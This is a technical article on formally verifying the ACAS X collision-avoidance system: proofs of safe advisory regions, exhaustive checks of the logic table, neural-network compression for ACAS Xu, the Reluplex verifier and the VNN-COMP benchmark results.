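The guarantee does not cover aircraft that depart from the model. In the example, the climb is safe for an intruder that starts 300 ft above and stays level. If the intruder instead climbs at 600 ft/min from the tenth second on, the ownship on its nominal path is only about 52 ft above it when the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other, and an NMAC occurs. A deviation can also help. Jeannin and colleagues note that an aircraft with a high vertical speed may be more likely to level off than to maintain that speed. Later papers, including *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022), extended the proofs to aircraft that maneuver.

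Even for aircraft that fly exactly as assumed, the theorems guarantee that an advisory from ACAS X's table is safe only where it satisfies the proven condition. Line 3 of the program describes an ideal system that computes the safe region before every advisory and issues only advisories that pass this test. The real ACAS X contains no such test, so the theorems do not establish that ACAS X itself is safe.

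## 2015 to 2017: Comparing the table with the proven regions

After proving the safe regions, the same team checked whether the ACAS Xa table issues its advisories inside them. They first checked a sample from run 12, the July 2014 build, and then every cut-point of run 13. Both comparisons covered only the logic table, not the surveillance software or the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight.

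### The run 13 table

Seven variables determine which advisory the run 13 table selects:

| Variable | Number of values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the ownship | 45 | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Vertical rate of the ownship | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Vertical rate of the intruder | 25 | −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot was following it | 33 | |
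| Horizontal distance | 101 | 0 to 200,000 ft |
| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 0 to 2,500 ft/s |
| Angle between the relative velocity and the line to the intruder | 37 | 0 to 180 degrees |

Multiplying these gives 648,591,384,375 cut-points. ACAS X uses two smaller tables instead of storing a separate set of scores for each cut-point. Jeannin and colleagues describe these tables as having 698,819 and 38,053,125 points, and the system interpolates them one after the other. The three horizontal variables have exactly 698,819 combinations, so the smaller table must be used to forecast when the intruder will come close. The larger one has 41 points for each combination of the other four variables, which fits a grid of 41 times to closest approach, as in the 2011 prototype. The advisory depends on both tables, so the comparison had to cover every combination of the variables.

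### Checking one cut-point

Nobody could simulate every possible flight from 648.6 billion starting points. The safe-region theorem makes this unnecessary, because it already covers every flight that complies with an advisory meeting the explicit condition. At each cut-point, the program only had to do some arithmetic:

1. Combine the two tables and pick the advisory with the best score.
2. Reduce the horizontal geometry to a head-on encounter.
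3. Insert the distances and speeds into the inequalities for that advisory.
4. If the advisory fails, test the other advisories that ACAS X could issue there.

A cut-point is a counterexample if its advisory fails and another one passes. If none passes, it is unresolvable.

In one counterexample from the 2015 paper, the intruder is 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft above, and the aircraft close head-on at 180 ft/s. The ownship climbs at 3,000 ft/min (50 ft/s) while the intruder descends at the same rate. With no advisory, the ownship would climb through the intruder's altitude after 12 seconds and be about 1,020 ft above it at closest approach.

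The table advises "do not climb". A pilot who responds immediately at a quarter of g levels off after gaining 155 ft. The aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally from 19.4 to 25 seconds after the advisory, and by the end of that interval the intruder has descended 1,250 ft. To stay more than 100 ft above the ownship throughout, it would have to start at

$$h > 1{,}250 + 155 + 100 = 1{,}505 \text{ ft}.$$

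The intruder starts 1,200 ft above the ownship, so the advisory fails. An advisory to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more passes. In the first 19.4 seconds, even the slowest compliant ownship would climb 486 ft while the intruder descends 972 ft, so the climb is safe for any intruder that starts less than 1,358 ft above.

This failure occurs even without worst-case assumptions about the pilot. If the pilot levels off as instructed and nothing else changes, the intruder is only 72 ft above the ownship when the aircraft come within 500 ft of each other, 19.4 seconds after the advisory. This is an NMAC, and the encounter would have been harmless without the advisory.

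Jeannin and colleagues inspected the table and found that a major cause was an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing. Too short an estimate would explain the advisory. If closest approach were 12 seconds away, continuing to climb would put both aircraft at the same altitude at that moment, while leveling off would leave them about 445 ft apart.

According to the 2015 paper, this counterexample led the developers to begin improving the timing estimates. In the later journal version, Jeannin and colleagues present a similar case, with an intruder 600 ft above and a closing speed of 200 ft/s, and state that the ACAS X team had independently found this behavior in simulations. In this case, the proof-based check confirmed a fault that ordinary testing could also find.

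### What the 97.7% includes

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues first tried the method on 4,461,600 head-on states of run 12 in which no advisory was yet in force. Of these, 44,306 (1.0%, although the paper prints 1.2%) failed the condition for a pilot who responds immediately. No advisory would have passed in 11,524 of the failures, but a different advisory would have passed in the other 32,782.

For run 13, Jeannin and colleagues published the results of two comparisons, and give the full 648.6 billion cut-points as the number examined in each:

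| Pilot delay | Safe or unresolvable | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 633.43 billion (97.7%) | 15.16 billion (2.3%) |
| None | 632.95 billion (97.6%) | 15.64 billion (2.4%) |

The 97.7% includes both the safe cut-points and those at which no advisory passes the test, for example because the intruder is already too close. The 2015 paper doesn't separate the two groups, but the journal study counted 11.59 billion unresolvable states for the same delay and limit on the pilot's acceleration. If that number applies here, about 96% of the cut-points were safe.

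Many of those cut-points would be safe whatever the table advised. At 71 of the 101 distances, the intruder is at least 6,000 ft away. From there, only one of the 37 angles can lead to an NMAC in the straight-line model, an exactly head-on approach. If the angle is 5 degrees off, the intruder passes at least 523 ft to the side. Horizontal geometry alone therefore makes more than two thirds of all cut-points safe, and every counterexample is among the rest.

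The 2.3% figure counts each cut-point once, however rarely aircraft are in that state, so it is not a probability either. In one published counterexample, the ownship climbs at 10,000 ft/min while the aircraft close at 2,350 ft/s, or nearly 1,400 knots. A different grid would give different percentages for the same behavior. The count mainly helps the developers decide where to look.

The 3-second delay was also optimistic, because the run 13 specification uses 3 seconds only for strengthened advisories and allows 5 seconds for a first advisory.

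### Allowing for a later correction

The engineers ran many of the counterexamples through the full ACAS X system, which often resolved them by issuing another advisory later. The journal study therefore added a comparison with the safeable regions. Jeannin and colleagues tested 16 settings, combining four pairs of delays with four limits on acceleration. The checks ran in parallel on a cluster of 10 computers with 48 processor cores each and took about eight days.

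In the table of results below, the delays are the times until the pilot starts to follow the first advisory and a possible second one. The acceleration limit applies while the pilot is not yet following any advisory. The numbers are safeable counterexamples, in millions:

| Acceleration limit | 0 and 1 s | 1 and 2 s | 3 and 5 s | 5 and 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 266.3 | 99.7 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
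| g/6 | 310.0 | 117.2 | 101.4 | 164.9 |
| g/3 | 353.2 | 138.6 | 277.7 | 544.7 |
| g/2 | 398.9 | 163.6 | 668.8 | 898.7 |

The same study repeated the stricter test for safe regions and found between 14.8 and 15.5 billion counterexamples. Allowing for a later correction thus removed at least 94% of them in every setting, which supports the designers' objection that most of the original counterexamples were false alarms.

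A state counts as a counterexample only if some other advisory would pass, and a slower pilot leaves fewer such alternatives. The drop in counterexamples in the top row, from 266.3 million to 31.6 million as the pilot becomes slower, is therefore not evidence of an improvement. Over the same row, the number of unresolvable states rises from 11.03 to 11.64 billion. Across all 16 settings it ranges from 11.03 to 14.23 billion, far above the number of counterexamples.

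The theorem for safeable regions also assumes no pilot delay, so it does not cover the 12 settings, out of 16, in which the pilot needs time to start following the first advisory.

### Which states the counts cover

The journal study's stricter test covered only the "about 196 billion" states in which the previous advisory was COC. The 2015 percentages may need to use this smaller total too, which would make the 15.16 billion counterexamples 7.7% of the states instead of 2.3%.

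The direct evidence suggests that the 2015 check covered the full 648.6 billion. The 2015 paper describes an exhaustive check of the cut-points, and one of its published counterexamples has "do not descend" as the previous advisory, so the check cannot have been limited to cases where the previous advisory was COC.

However, the journal's own figures are inconsistent. COC is one of the 33 values for the previous advisory, and each value accounts for 19.65 billion cut-points. A misplaced decimal point would explain the 196 billion, but then the results would be impossible, because every setting of the stricter test has at least 25.7 billion counterexamples and unresolvable states combined. The two studies also report nearly the same counts. For a 3-second delay and a limit of g/3, the journal reports 14.95 billion counterexamples and the 2015 study reports 15.16 billion, which is surprising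 if one check covered more than three times as many states as the other. The 2.3% figure is better supported, but the publications don't fully settle the matter.

### A case that no later advisory corrects

Safeable counterexamples matter more than the others because the first advisory may leave no later advisory that the proof can guarantee is safe. In an example from the journal study, the ownship is descending at 2,000 ft/min and the intruder at 3,000 ft/min. The intruder is 300 ft above and 1,500 ft away, and the closing speed is 90 ft/s. The intruder will pass slightly to the side, but so slowly that the aircraft stay within 500 ft of each other horizontally for seven seconds, from 12.6 to 19.6 seconds after the start.

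The table advises the ownship to maintain at least its current rate of descent. The pilot starts to follow this after 5 seconds and can start to follow a second advisory after 7 seconds. Assume that the pilot keeps the descent rate steady until then and responds at a quarter of g:

| Second advisory | Result |
|---|---|
| Descend at 2,500 ft/min | The intruder comes down to within about 74 ft of the ownship |
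| Climb at 2,500 ft/min | The ownship is only about 36 ft above the intruder when they come within 500 ft horizontally |

Both the stronger descent and the climb end in an NMAC. The stronger descent fails because the intruder is already descending faster than 2,500 ft/min, the steepest descent ACAS X can advise. The climb fails because it starts too late. If the first advisory had been "do not descend", the pilot would have begun to pull up at 5 seconds instead of 7. A climb as the second advisory would then have put the ownship about 142 ft above the intruder when they came close.

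The team turned safeable counterexamples into short test encounters and shared them with the ACAS X designers. Unlike encounters drawn from a traffic model, these start with little margin for correction, and the check has already shown that a better sequence of advisories exists within the model's assumptions.

### Between the cut-points

The comparison tested the advisories only at the cut-points. Between them, where ACAS X interpolates the scores, an advisory can win in the middle of a cell even if it wins at none of the corners. With three advisories, two neighboring cut-points and invented scores (lower is better), this looks as follows:

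| Advisory | Cut-point A | Halfway | Cut-point B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | **0.01** | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Do not climb | 0.03 | **0.03** | 0.03 |
| Descend | 0.09 | 0.05 | **0.01** |

Climbing is best at A and descending is best at B. "Do not climb" is second best at both, but best in the middle half of the interval. Checking only the two cut-points would test whether climbing is safe at A and descending is safe at B, but would miss the "do not climb" advisory the pilot receives between them. The table has six continuous variables, so a real cell has many more corners, and the areas where each advisory is best can have complicated shapes.

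If one advisory scores best at every corner, it also scores best everywhere inside, because a weighted average preserves the order of the scores. Jeannin and colleagues state that checking the corners for safety is then enough, but this doesn't follow for the safeable regions. In the worked example, intruders in a band less than 60 ft high failed the condition, while those just above and below it passed. Beyond 400 ft of relative altitude, the cut-points are 100 ft or more apart, so such a band can lie entirely between two cut-points that both pass.

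For cells whose corners disagree, the team proposed flagging the cell if an advisory is unsafe somewhere in it and selected somewhere in it. The advisory may not be selected where it is unsafe, so this test can raise false alarms. Engineers could then divide a flagged cell into smaller ones and repeat the test. The safe regions suit this method because their formulas apply to any position and speed, not just to the cut-points. But the journal study covered only the cut-points, and Jeannin and colleagues call it a "(thorough) test of the ACAS X logic tables, but not a verification".

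### Other parts of the system

Even at a cut-point, the pilot may hear a different advisory from the table's, because in flight ACAS X adds online costs, which Jeannin and colleagues call online scores. Some account for the ground or for coordination with another aircraft that carries ACAS X. Online scores can replace a safe advisory with an unsafe one, or the reverse. For instance, the ban on advisories just after tracking begins can suppress a climb that the table selects correctly. The team left the online scores out because including them would have made the comparison several orders of magnitude larger. This also excluded most encounters with several intruders or with an intruder that has its own collision avoidance system, since ACAS X typically handles those through online scores.

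Finally, the check looked up advisories in the table using the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft. The real system averages over possible states, so it may choose a different advisory from the one the table gives for the true state. Jeannin and colleagues describe perfect knowledge as the best case for the system. A counterexample under these conditions points to a weakness in the table itself, but passing the check is little evidence of how well the system works with poor measurements.

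### Building the safe regions into ACAS X

A comparison can find unsafe advisories, but somebody still has to remove them. In 2015, Jeannin and colleagues were discussing three ways to do this with the developers:

1. **Change the optimization.** The MDP would assign a prohibitive cost to any advisory outside its safe region. The optimizer could then plan around the restriction, but the team had not determined how large the cost should be.
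2. **Check the final advisory in flight.** If the advisory fails the safety condition, another component replaces it with a safe one. This follows ModelPlex, a method for monitoring whether a running system stays within its proven model. It offers the strongest guarantee as long as the aircraft behave as the model assumes, but it adds a new decision-making component to the system.
3. **Add an online score.** ACAS X would penalize unsafe advisories in flight, using a mechanism that it already has. The size of the penalty and its interaction with the other online scores would need further study.

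The second option would also deal with interpolation, because it tests the chosen advisory at the aircraft's actual position. The first option applies a penalty only at the cut-points, so an unsafe advisory could still be selected between them.

All three need a rule for states in which no advisory passes. Such states account for more than 10 billion cut-points, and ACAS X can't just withhold advisories there, since an advisory without a guarantee may still lower the risk. Enforcing the strict safe regions would rule out many of the mild first advisories that the designers wanted to keep, and would probably lead to more disruptive alerts. Using the safeable regions instead would reduce this problem.

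Nothing published indicates that ACAS X adopted any of the three. The journal version reports test encounters and a correction in a later revision, but no built-in safety check. Research on the idea did continue. In 2019, *Provably Safe Controller Synthesis Using Safety Proofs as Building Blocks*, by Kouskoulas, Schmidt and colleagues, described a controller that selects from a dictionary of maneuver sequences and uses proven safety conditions to determine which of them it may combine.

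*Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes this work as a fallback controller, which takes over from the main controller when only a particular action can still prevent a collision. It also reports that the two controllers can interfere with each other, so that the vehicle stays safe but makes little progress toward its goal, a drawback that would matter for the second proposal. This led the Johns Hopkins group to look for ways to verify the main controller directly, including when it is a neural network.

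## 2016 to 2026: Replacing the table with neural networks and checking their outputs

Neural networks entered the ACAS X program because a table for an early version of ACAS Xu, the variant for large unmanned aircraft, did not fit into aircraft computers. The table covered only turn advisories. A team from Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained networks to imitate it. Researchers then proved or refuted statements about the outputs of 45 such networks, an early prototype still used to benchmark verification tools.

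### A table of 600 million scores

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a table with seven variables:

| Variable | Symbol |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | $\rho$ |
| Direction to the intruder, counterclockwise from the ownship's heading | $\theta$ |
| Heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's | $\psi$ |
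| Speed of the ownship | $v_{own}$ |
| Speed of the intruder | $v_{int}$ |
| Time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation | $\tau$ |
| Previous advisory | $a_{prev}$ |

Here the advisories change the horizontal motion, whereas those in the 2011 prototype changed the vertical motion. The system chooses among COC, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The vertical motion appears only as the time $\tau$, much as the horizontal motion entered the prototype only as a forecast.

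The grid has 120 million points with five scores each, so at four bytes per score the table takes more than 2 gigabytes. The engineers had already thinned it by a factor of 180, from hundreds of gigabytes. Modern hardware could easily hold 2 gigabytes, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, so the team wanted a version that runs on the computers already in service. Julian and colleagues know of no formal size limit for these computers, but estimate that a version under 120 megabytes would be small enough.

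Storing each score in two bytes instead of four had worked well for the airliner tables, but it would still leave this table at about 1.2 gigabytes. Methods that exploit the table's symmetries also fell short. A linear formula fitted to the scores had a typical error of 17.9, about the standard deviation of the scores themselves, so it was hardly better than guessing the average everywhere. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory from the table's in more than 6% of the grid states.

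### Forty-five small networks

A neural network computes its outputs in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. These networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z).$$

An aircraft has to store only the weights and constants. A single network for the whole table saved enough space but took much longer to evaluate than the table. The team therefore trained a separate small network for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time $\tau$ (0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 seconds), for a total of 45 networks. Each network has the remaining five variables as inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and five outputs, one score per advisory.

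Such a network has 13,305 weights and constants:

$$\underbrace{5 \cdot 50 + 50}_{\text{first hidden layer}} + \underbrace{5\,(50 \cdot 50 + 50)}_{\text{five more}} + \underbrace{50 \cdot 5 + 5}_{\text{outputs}} = 13{,}305.$$

All 45 together have about 600,000, a thousandth of the 600 million scores in the table, and fill about 2.4 megabytes.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the table's. The usual loss is the average squared error, but the two best advisories often have nearly equal scores, so even a tiny error can swap them and change what the aircraft does. Training the network to predict only the best advisory would avoid this but lose the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to average over several possible states when sensor readings are uncertain.

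Julian and colleagues used an asymmetric loss. In this version of the table, the *highest* score wins. With $Q_a$ for the table's score of advisory $a$ and $\hat{Q}_a$ for the network's, the loss at one state has the form

$$\sum_a w_a\,(\hat{Q}_a - Q_a)^2, \qquad w_a = \begin{cases} 4c & \text{if } a \text{ is best and } \hat{Q}_a < Q_a, \\ c & \text{if } a \text{ is not best and } \hat{Q}_a > Q_a, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

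where $c$ is greater than 1. The factor of 4 compensates for there being four other advisories for every best one.

Suppose the table gives a left turn 10.0 and a right turn 9.9. A network that outputs 9.9 and 10.0 changes the advisory, while one that outputs 10.1 and 9.8 keeps it. The plain squared error is 0.02 in both cases, but the asymmetric loss is $0.05c$ when the advisory changes and 0.02 when it doesn't. The network reproduced the table's turning advisories in 72 to 74% of states with the plain loss and in 90 to 94% with the asymmetric loss.

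As a side effect, the loss widened the gap between the best advisory's score and the others, so the online costs, which ACAS X adds to the scores in flight, could no longer change the advisory when they were supposed to. In simulations, the networks produced more reversals than expected. The team then retrained them, choosing the best advisory from the table only after adding the online costs.

### How the networks compared with the table

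The team simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise. A "split" is an advisory that ends too early, so the system has to alert again.

| | NMAC | Alert | Reversal | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 0.0001472 | 0.6705 | 0.0270 | 0.0969 |
| First networks | 0.0001846 | 0.5668 | 0.0475 | 0.0701 |
| Final networks | 0.0001451 | 0.6513 | 0.0314 | 0.0801 |

The first set of networks had 25% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) than the table. Retraining with online costs improved the final set, and so did a simpler training target. The team removed a penalty on "clear of conflict" (COC) from the table before training and added it back afterward.

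Julian and colleagues conclude that the final networks improve on the table in everything except reversals, which rose by 16%. The improvement is clear for alerts and splits but much less certain for safety. If every encounter counts equally, the probabilities correspond to 1,472 NMACs with the table and 1,451 with the networks. A difference of 21 could easily be chance, unless the two systems fail in almost exactly the same encounters. The figures support the conclusion that the networks are no less safe than the table, which is remarkable given that they compress it a thousandfold.

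The networks might outperform the table they copy in places, plausibly because their scores change smoothly. This table uses the scores of the nearest grid point, so its scores change abruptly midway between grid points. In one simulated encounter, the networks alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC that the table did not.

Still, 10 million encounters include only a finite number of states, and nobody has checked the network's outputs for the states in between. The comparison of the airliner table with the safe regions had the same difficulty between cut-points. But the table's interpolated scores are weighted averages of entries that someone can look up, whereas a network's score at any state depends on all its layers.

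### From a network to linear constraints

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) dealt with the states in between by treating the network as a set of equations. Two of the network designers, Julian and Kochenderfer, were on the team. Given a network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs, their program searches the region for a counterexample, an input that violates the claim. If it shows that none exists, the claim holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

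Everything in this search is linear except the ReLUs. The region is a set of limits on the inputs, each neuron's weighted sum is a linear equation, and "COC has the lowest score" is a handful of linear inequalities. Each ReLU has two linear pieces. It is *active* when its input $z$ is at least 0 and it outputs $z$, and *inactive* when $z$ is at most 0 and it outputs 0. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is one linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, can determine whether a solution exists.

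The difficulty is the number of cases. With 300 ReLUs there are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Most cannot occur, but no method is known that rules them out quickly in every network. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete by building logical formulas out of neurons. For inputs that are 0 or 1, for instance, the expression

$$1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

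is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A fast method for all ReLU networks would therefore also solve every logic puzzle of this kind, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

### Two neurons by hand

The paper's own example has one input $x$, two neurons and one output $y$:

$$p = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad q = \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = p + q.$$

(Katz and colleagues describe the output as identical to the input. With these equations that is true only if $x$ is not negative, since $y$ is the absolute value of $x$.)

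Reluplex can check, for example, whether a network has an input between 0 and 1 that produces an output between 0.5 and 1. It treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, whose values can temporarily violate the ReLU function. It starts with all values at zero and repairs one violation at a time.

| Step | $x$ | $p_{in}$ | $p_{out}$ | $q_{in}$ | $q_{out}$ | $y$ | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
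| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $y$ is below 0.5 |
| Raise $y$, and $p_{out}$ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $p_{out}$ is not $\text{ReLU}(p_{in})$ |
| Raise $p_{in}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $p_{in}$ is not $x$ |
| Raise $x$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | $q_{in}$ is not $-x$ |
| Lower $q_{in}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Nothing |

The answer is $x = 0.5$. The search found it without splitting into cases based on whether a ReLU was active, which is how Reluplex saves time compared with listing all the cases.

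Proving that *no* solution exists can require those cases. Take inputs between −1 and 1 and the claim that $y$ is always below 1.5. Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so limits on the separate neurons show only that $y$ is at most 2. Splitting on the sign of $x$ settles the matter:

- If $x \ge 0$, then $p = x$ and $q = 0$, so $y = x \le 1$.
- If $x \le 0$, then $p = 0$ and $q = -x$, so $y = -x \le 1$.

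Neither case allows an output of 1.5, so the claim holds.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex repaired each ReLU up to five times before splitting on it. It also kept deriving tighter limits for the variables. If a ReLU's input is always positive or always negative within these limits, Reluplex does not need to split on it. After Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, these limits often determined the state of all the others.

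Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries that all had solutions, allowing four hours for each. Among the general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three within a second each but ran out of time on the other five, where it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on any query.

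### The ten properties

The main experiment checked ten properties of the 45 networks. For these networks, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen, the reverse of the convention in the compression paper. Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians.

| | Situation | Claim | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder at least 55,948 ft away and far slower than the ownship | The score of COC is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts |
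| 2 | Same | COC does not have the worst score | 36 | 1 holds, 35 violated |
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead, head-on | Not COC | 42 | All hold |
| 4 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 ft ahead, flying the same way but slower | Not COC | 42 | All hold |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 ft away, ahead on the left, flying the opposite way | Strong right | 1 | Holds |
| 6 | Intruder 12,000 to 62,000 ft away and at least 40 degrees off the nose | COC | 1 | Holds |
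| 7 | Vertical separation lasts another 100 s | No strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Vertical separation lasts another 100 s, intruder behind on the right, previous advisory weak left | COC or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Intruder 2,000 to 7,000 ft away on the right, both aircraft slow, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Holds |
| 10 | Intruder 36,000 to 60,760 ft away and at least 40 degrees off the nose, previous advisory strong left | COC | 1 | Holds |

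Written out, property 3 says that COC does not have the lowest score if

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{own} \ge 980,\quad v_{int} \ge 960.$$

The intruder is then within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and its course is within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite.

Reluplex checked 171 property-network pairs in total. It proved that the property held in 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time on 5. The completed checks took about ten days of computing, including four and a half days for property 1 and 50 hours for property 6, which was checked on a single network.

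The 35 violations of property 2 didn't lead to any change in the networks. Katz and colleagues examined them and judged the behavior acceptable, because the networks strongly favor repeating their previous advisory and so, after a turn, may rate COC worst even for an intruder more than nine nautical miles away. This may well be right, but then property 2 was a wrong guess about what the system should do, and only the violations revealed the mistake. Property 1 is also weaker than it seems, because a network can give COC a score of at most 1,500 and still advise something else that scores lower.

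The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network's advisory and the table's. The designers had already noticed it in simulations and intended to fix it by retraining the network.

Property 7, which Reluplex could not decide, covers nearly every input its network can receive: every direction, every relative heading, and all distances up to ten nautical miles. Property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of that space, assuming the same top speed of 1,200 ft/s. The fraction doesn't measure importance, since head-on encounters at close range matter more than most states. But 84 of the 130 proofs concern two very small regions, and the rest of the input space remains mostly unexamined.

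Reluplex can also check *local robustness*, which means that the advisory stays the same when every input changes by at most $\delta$. Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary points of one network with $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.1. At two of the points, Reluplex found that the advisory could change for $\delta = 0.05$ and proved that it could not for $\delta = 0.025$. The other three were robust for every $\delta$ tested, though checking the largest $\delta$ took up to four hours. Each proof covers small sensor errors around only one of infinitely many states.

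### From days to seconds

Later verifiers are faster mainly because they derive better limits before they split. In the two-neuron example, treating the neurons separately gave an upper limit of 2. A better method keeps each limit as a linear function of the input. For $x$ between −1 and 1, the ReLUs satisfy

$$p \le \frac{1+x}{2}, \qquad q \le \frac{1-x}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y \le \frac{1+x}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2} = 1.$$

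The two terms in $x$ cancel, and the claim follows without any split. This method is called *linear bound propagation*. If the resulting limit is still too loose, the verifier divides the problem into parts and computes new limits for each, a scheme called *branch and bound*. A graphics processor can work on many parts at once. The verifier can split on the state of a ReLU, as Reluplex does, or divide the input into smaller regions. Dividing the input suits ACAS Xu because its networks have only five inputs.

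Researchers compare these tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. The organizers did not rank the tools at the first event, according to SAIL (2020), a research group that entered two of its own. The aim was to standardize and share benchmarks. The competition has since begun ranking the tools, which run on rented cloud computers of equal cost. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

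In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the ACAS Xu benchmark as 186 instances: properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and properties 5 to 10 on one network each. Each tool is limited to 116 seconds per instance so that the whole set fits into six hours. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

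*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that the tools that solved instances 94 to 98 took between 1 and 28 seconds on each. Reluplex had averaged 11 minutes per network on property 3. Better hardware explains part of the difference, but the newer times may include several seconds of startup time.

The same list marks instances 96, 97 and 98 as violated, while the instances around them are proved. If the numbering starts at zero and follows the order of properties and networks, these three are property 3 on the networks for a previous advisory of COC and a $\tau$ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. Katz and colleagues did not apply property 3 to those three networks. With a minute or more until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, COC can be sensible for an intruder straight ahead. The benchmark includes 15 pairs of a property and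 a network that Katz and colleagues left out, and a violation in one of them is a correct answer to the benchmark instance but not necessarily a fault in the network.

In 2025, ACAS Xu was one of 16 benchmarks in the regular track, which is made up of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for. α,β-CROWN ranked first of seven tools, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT. α,β-CROWN combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this design.

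Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) rank 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. ACAS Xu was still in use as a benchmark, since the team behind the tool ACT lists it among its benchmarks.

ACAS Xu is now one of the small verification benchmarks. Each of its networks has 13,000 parameters, while the largest image classifier in the 2025 competition had 138 million. Many established benchmark instances have become so easy that they no longer distinguish good verifiers from one another. One team that year therefore used a program that rewrites networks from old benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, into equivalent networks that are harder to verify.

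### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it and looking at the scores. If a tool reports that a property holds, there is no input to run, so users have to trust the tool, which may contain a bug. The competition therefore includes benchmarks with answers known in advance. In one of them, every instance has a well-hidden counterexample, so any claim of a proof is probably wrong.

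A subtler problem is that most verification algorithms assume networks compute with real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum to $10^8$. Reordering the calculation as $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Two machines that add up a neuron's inputs in a different order can therefore get slightly different scores from the same network, and both scores can differ from the real-number result in the proof.

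The verifier, Reluplex, also rounded its own calculations. It used floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. After every 5,000 steps it measured the accumulated error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence in their results, including the 130 proofs, but doesn't guarantee them.

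In 2025 the problem affected the competition itself. Some counterexamples violated a property on the machine that found them but not on the organizers' machine. Kaulen and colleagues published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it missed the violation by no more than one millionth. Under the second rule, two tools swapped places, and the number of wrong or unsupported answers rose from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox, a tool that samples inputs and does not claim that its "holds" verdicts are proofs. (These counts cover all the regular benchmarks, not just ACAS Xu.)

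However, a property can hold exactly as written and fail once a tolerance slightly relaxes its limits, so one tool could prove it while another produced a counterexample, and both would be right. Ladner and colleagues report a compromise for 2026. A counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region. If its output misses the violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers don't use the result to penalize a tool that claimed a proof. The organizers also specified a single version of the software that evaluates the networks. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but as they point out, the reference evaluation is itself a rounded calculation.

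For a network in an aircraft, one could prove the property with a margin. If COC always scores at least $m$ above the best advisory in exact arithmetic, and the onboard computer changes each score by less than $m/2$, then the onboard network cannot choose COC either. This requires a limit on that computer's rounding error, which a standard benchmark query does not provide. Another approach is PyRAT, whose developers state that the limits it computes stay valid under floating-point rounding.

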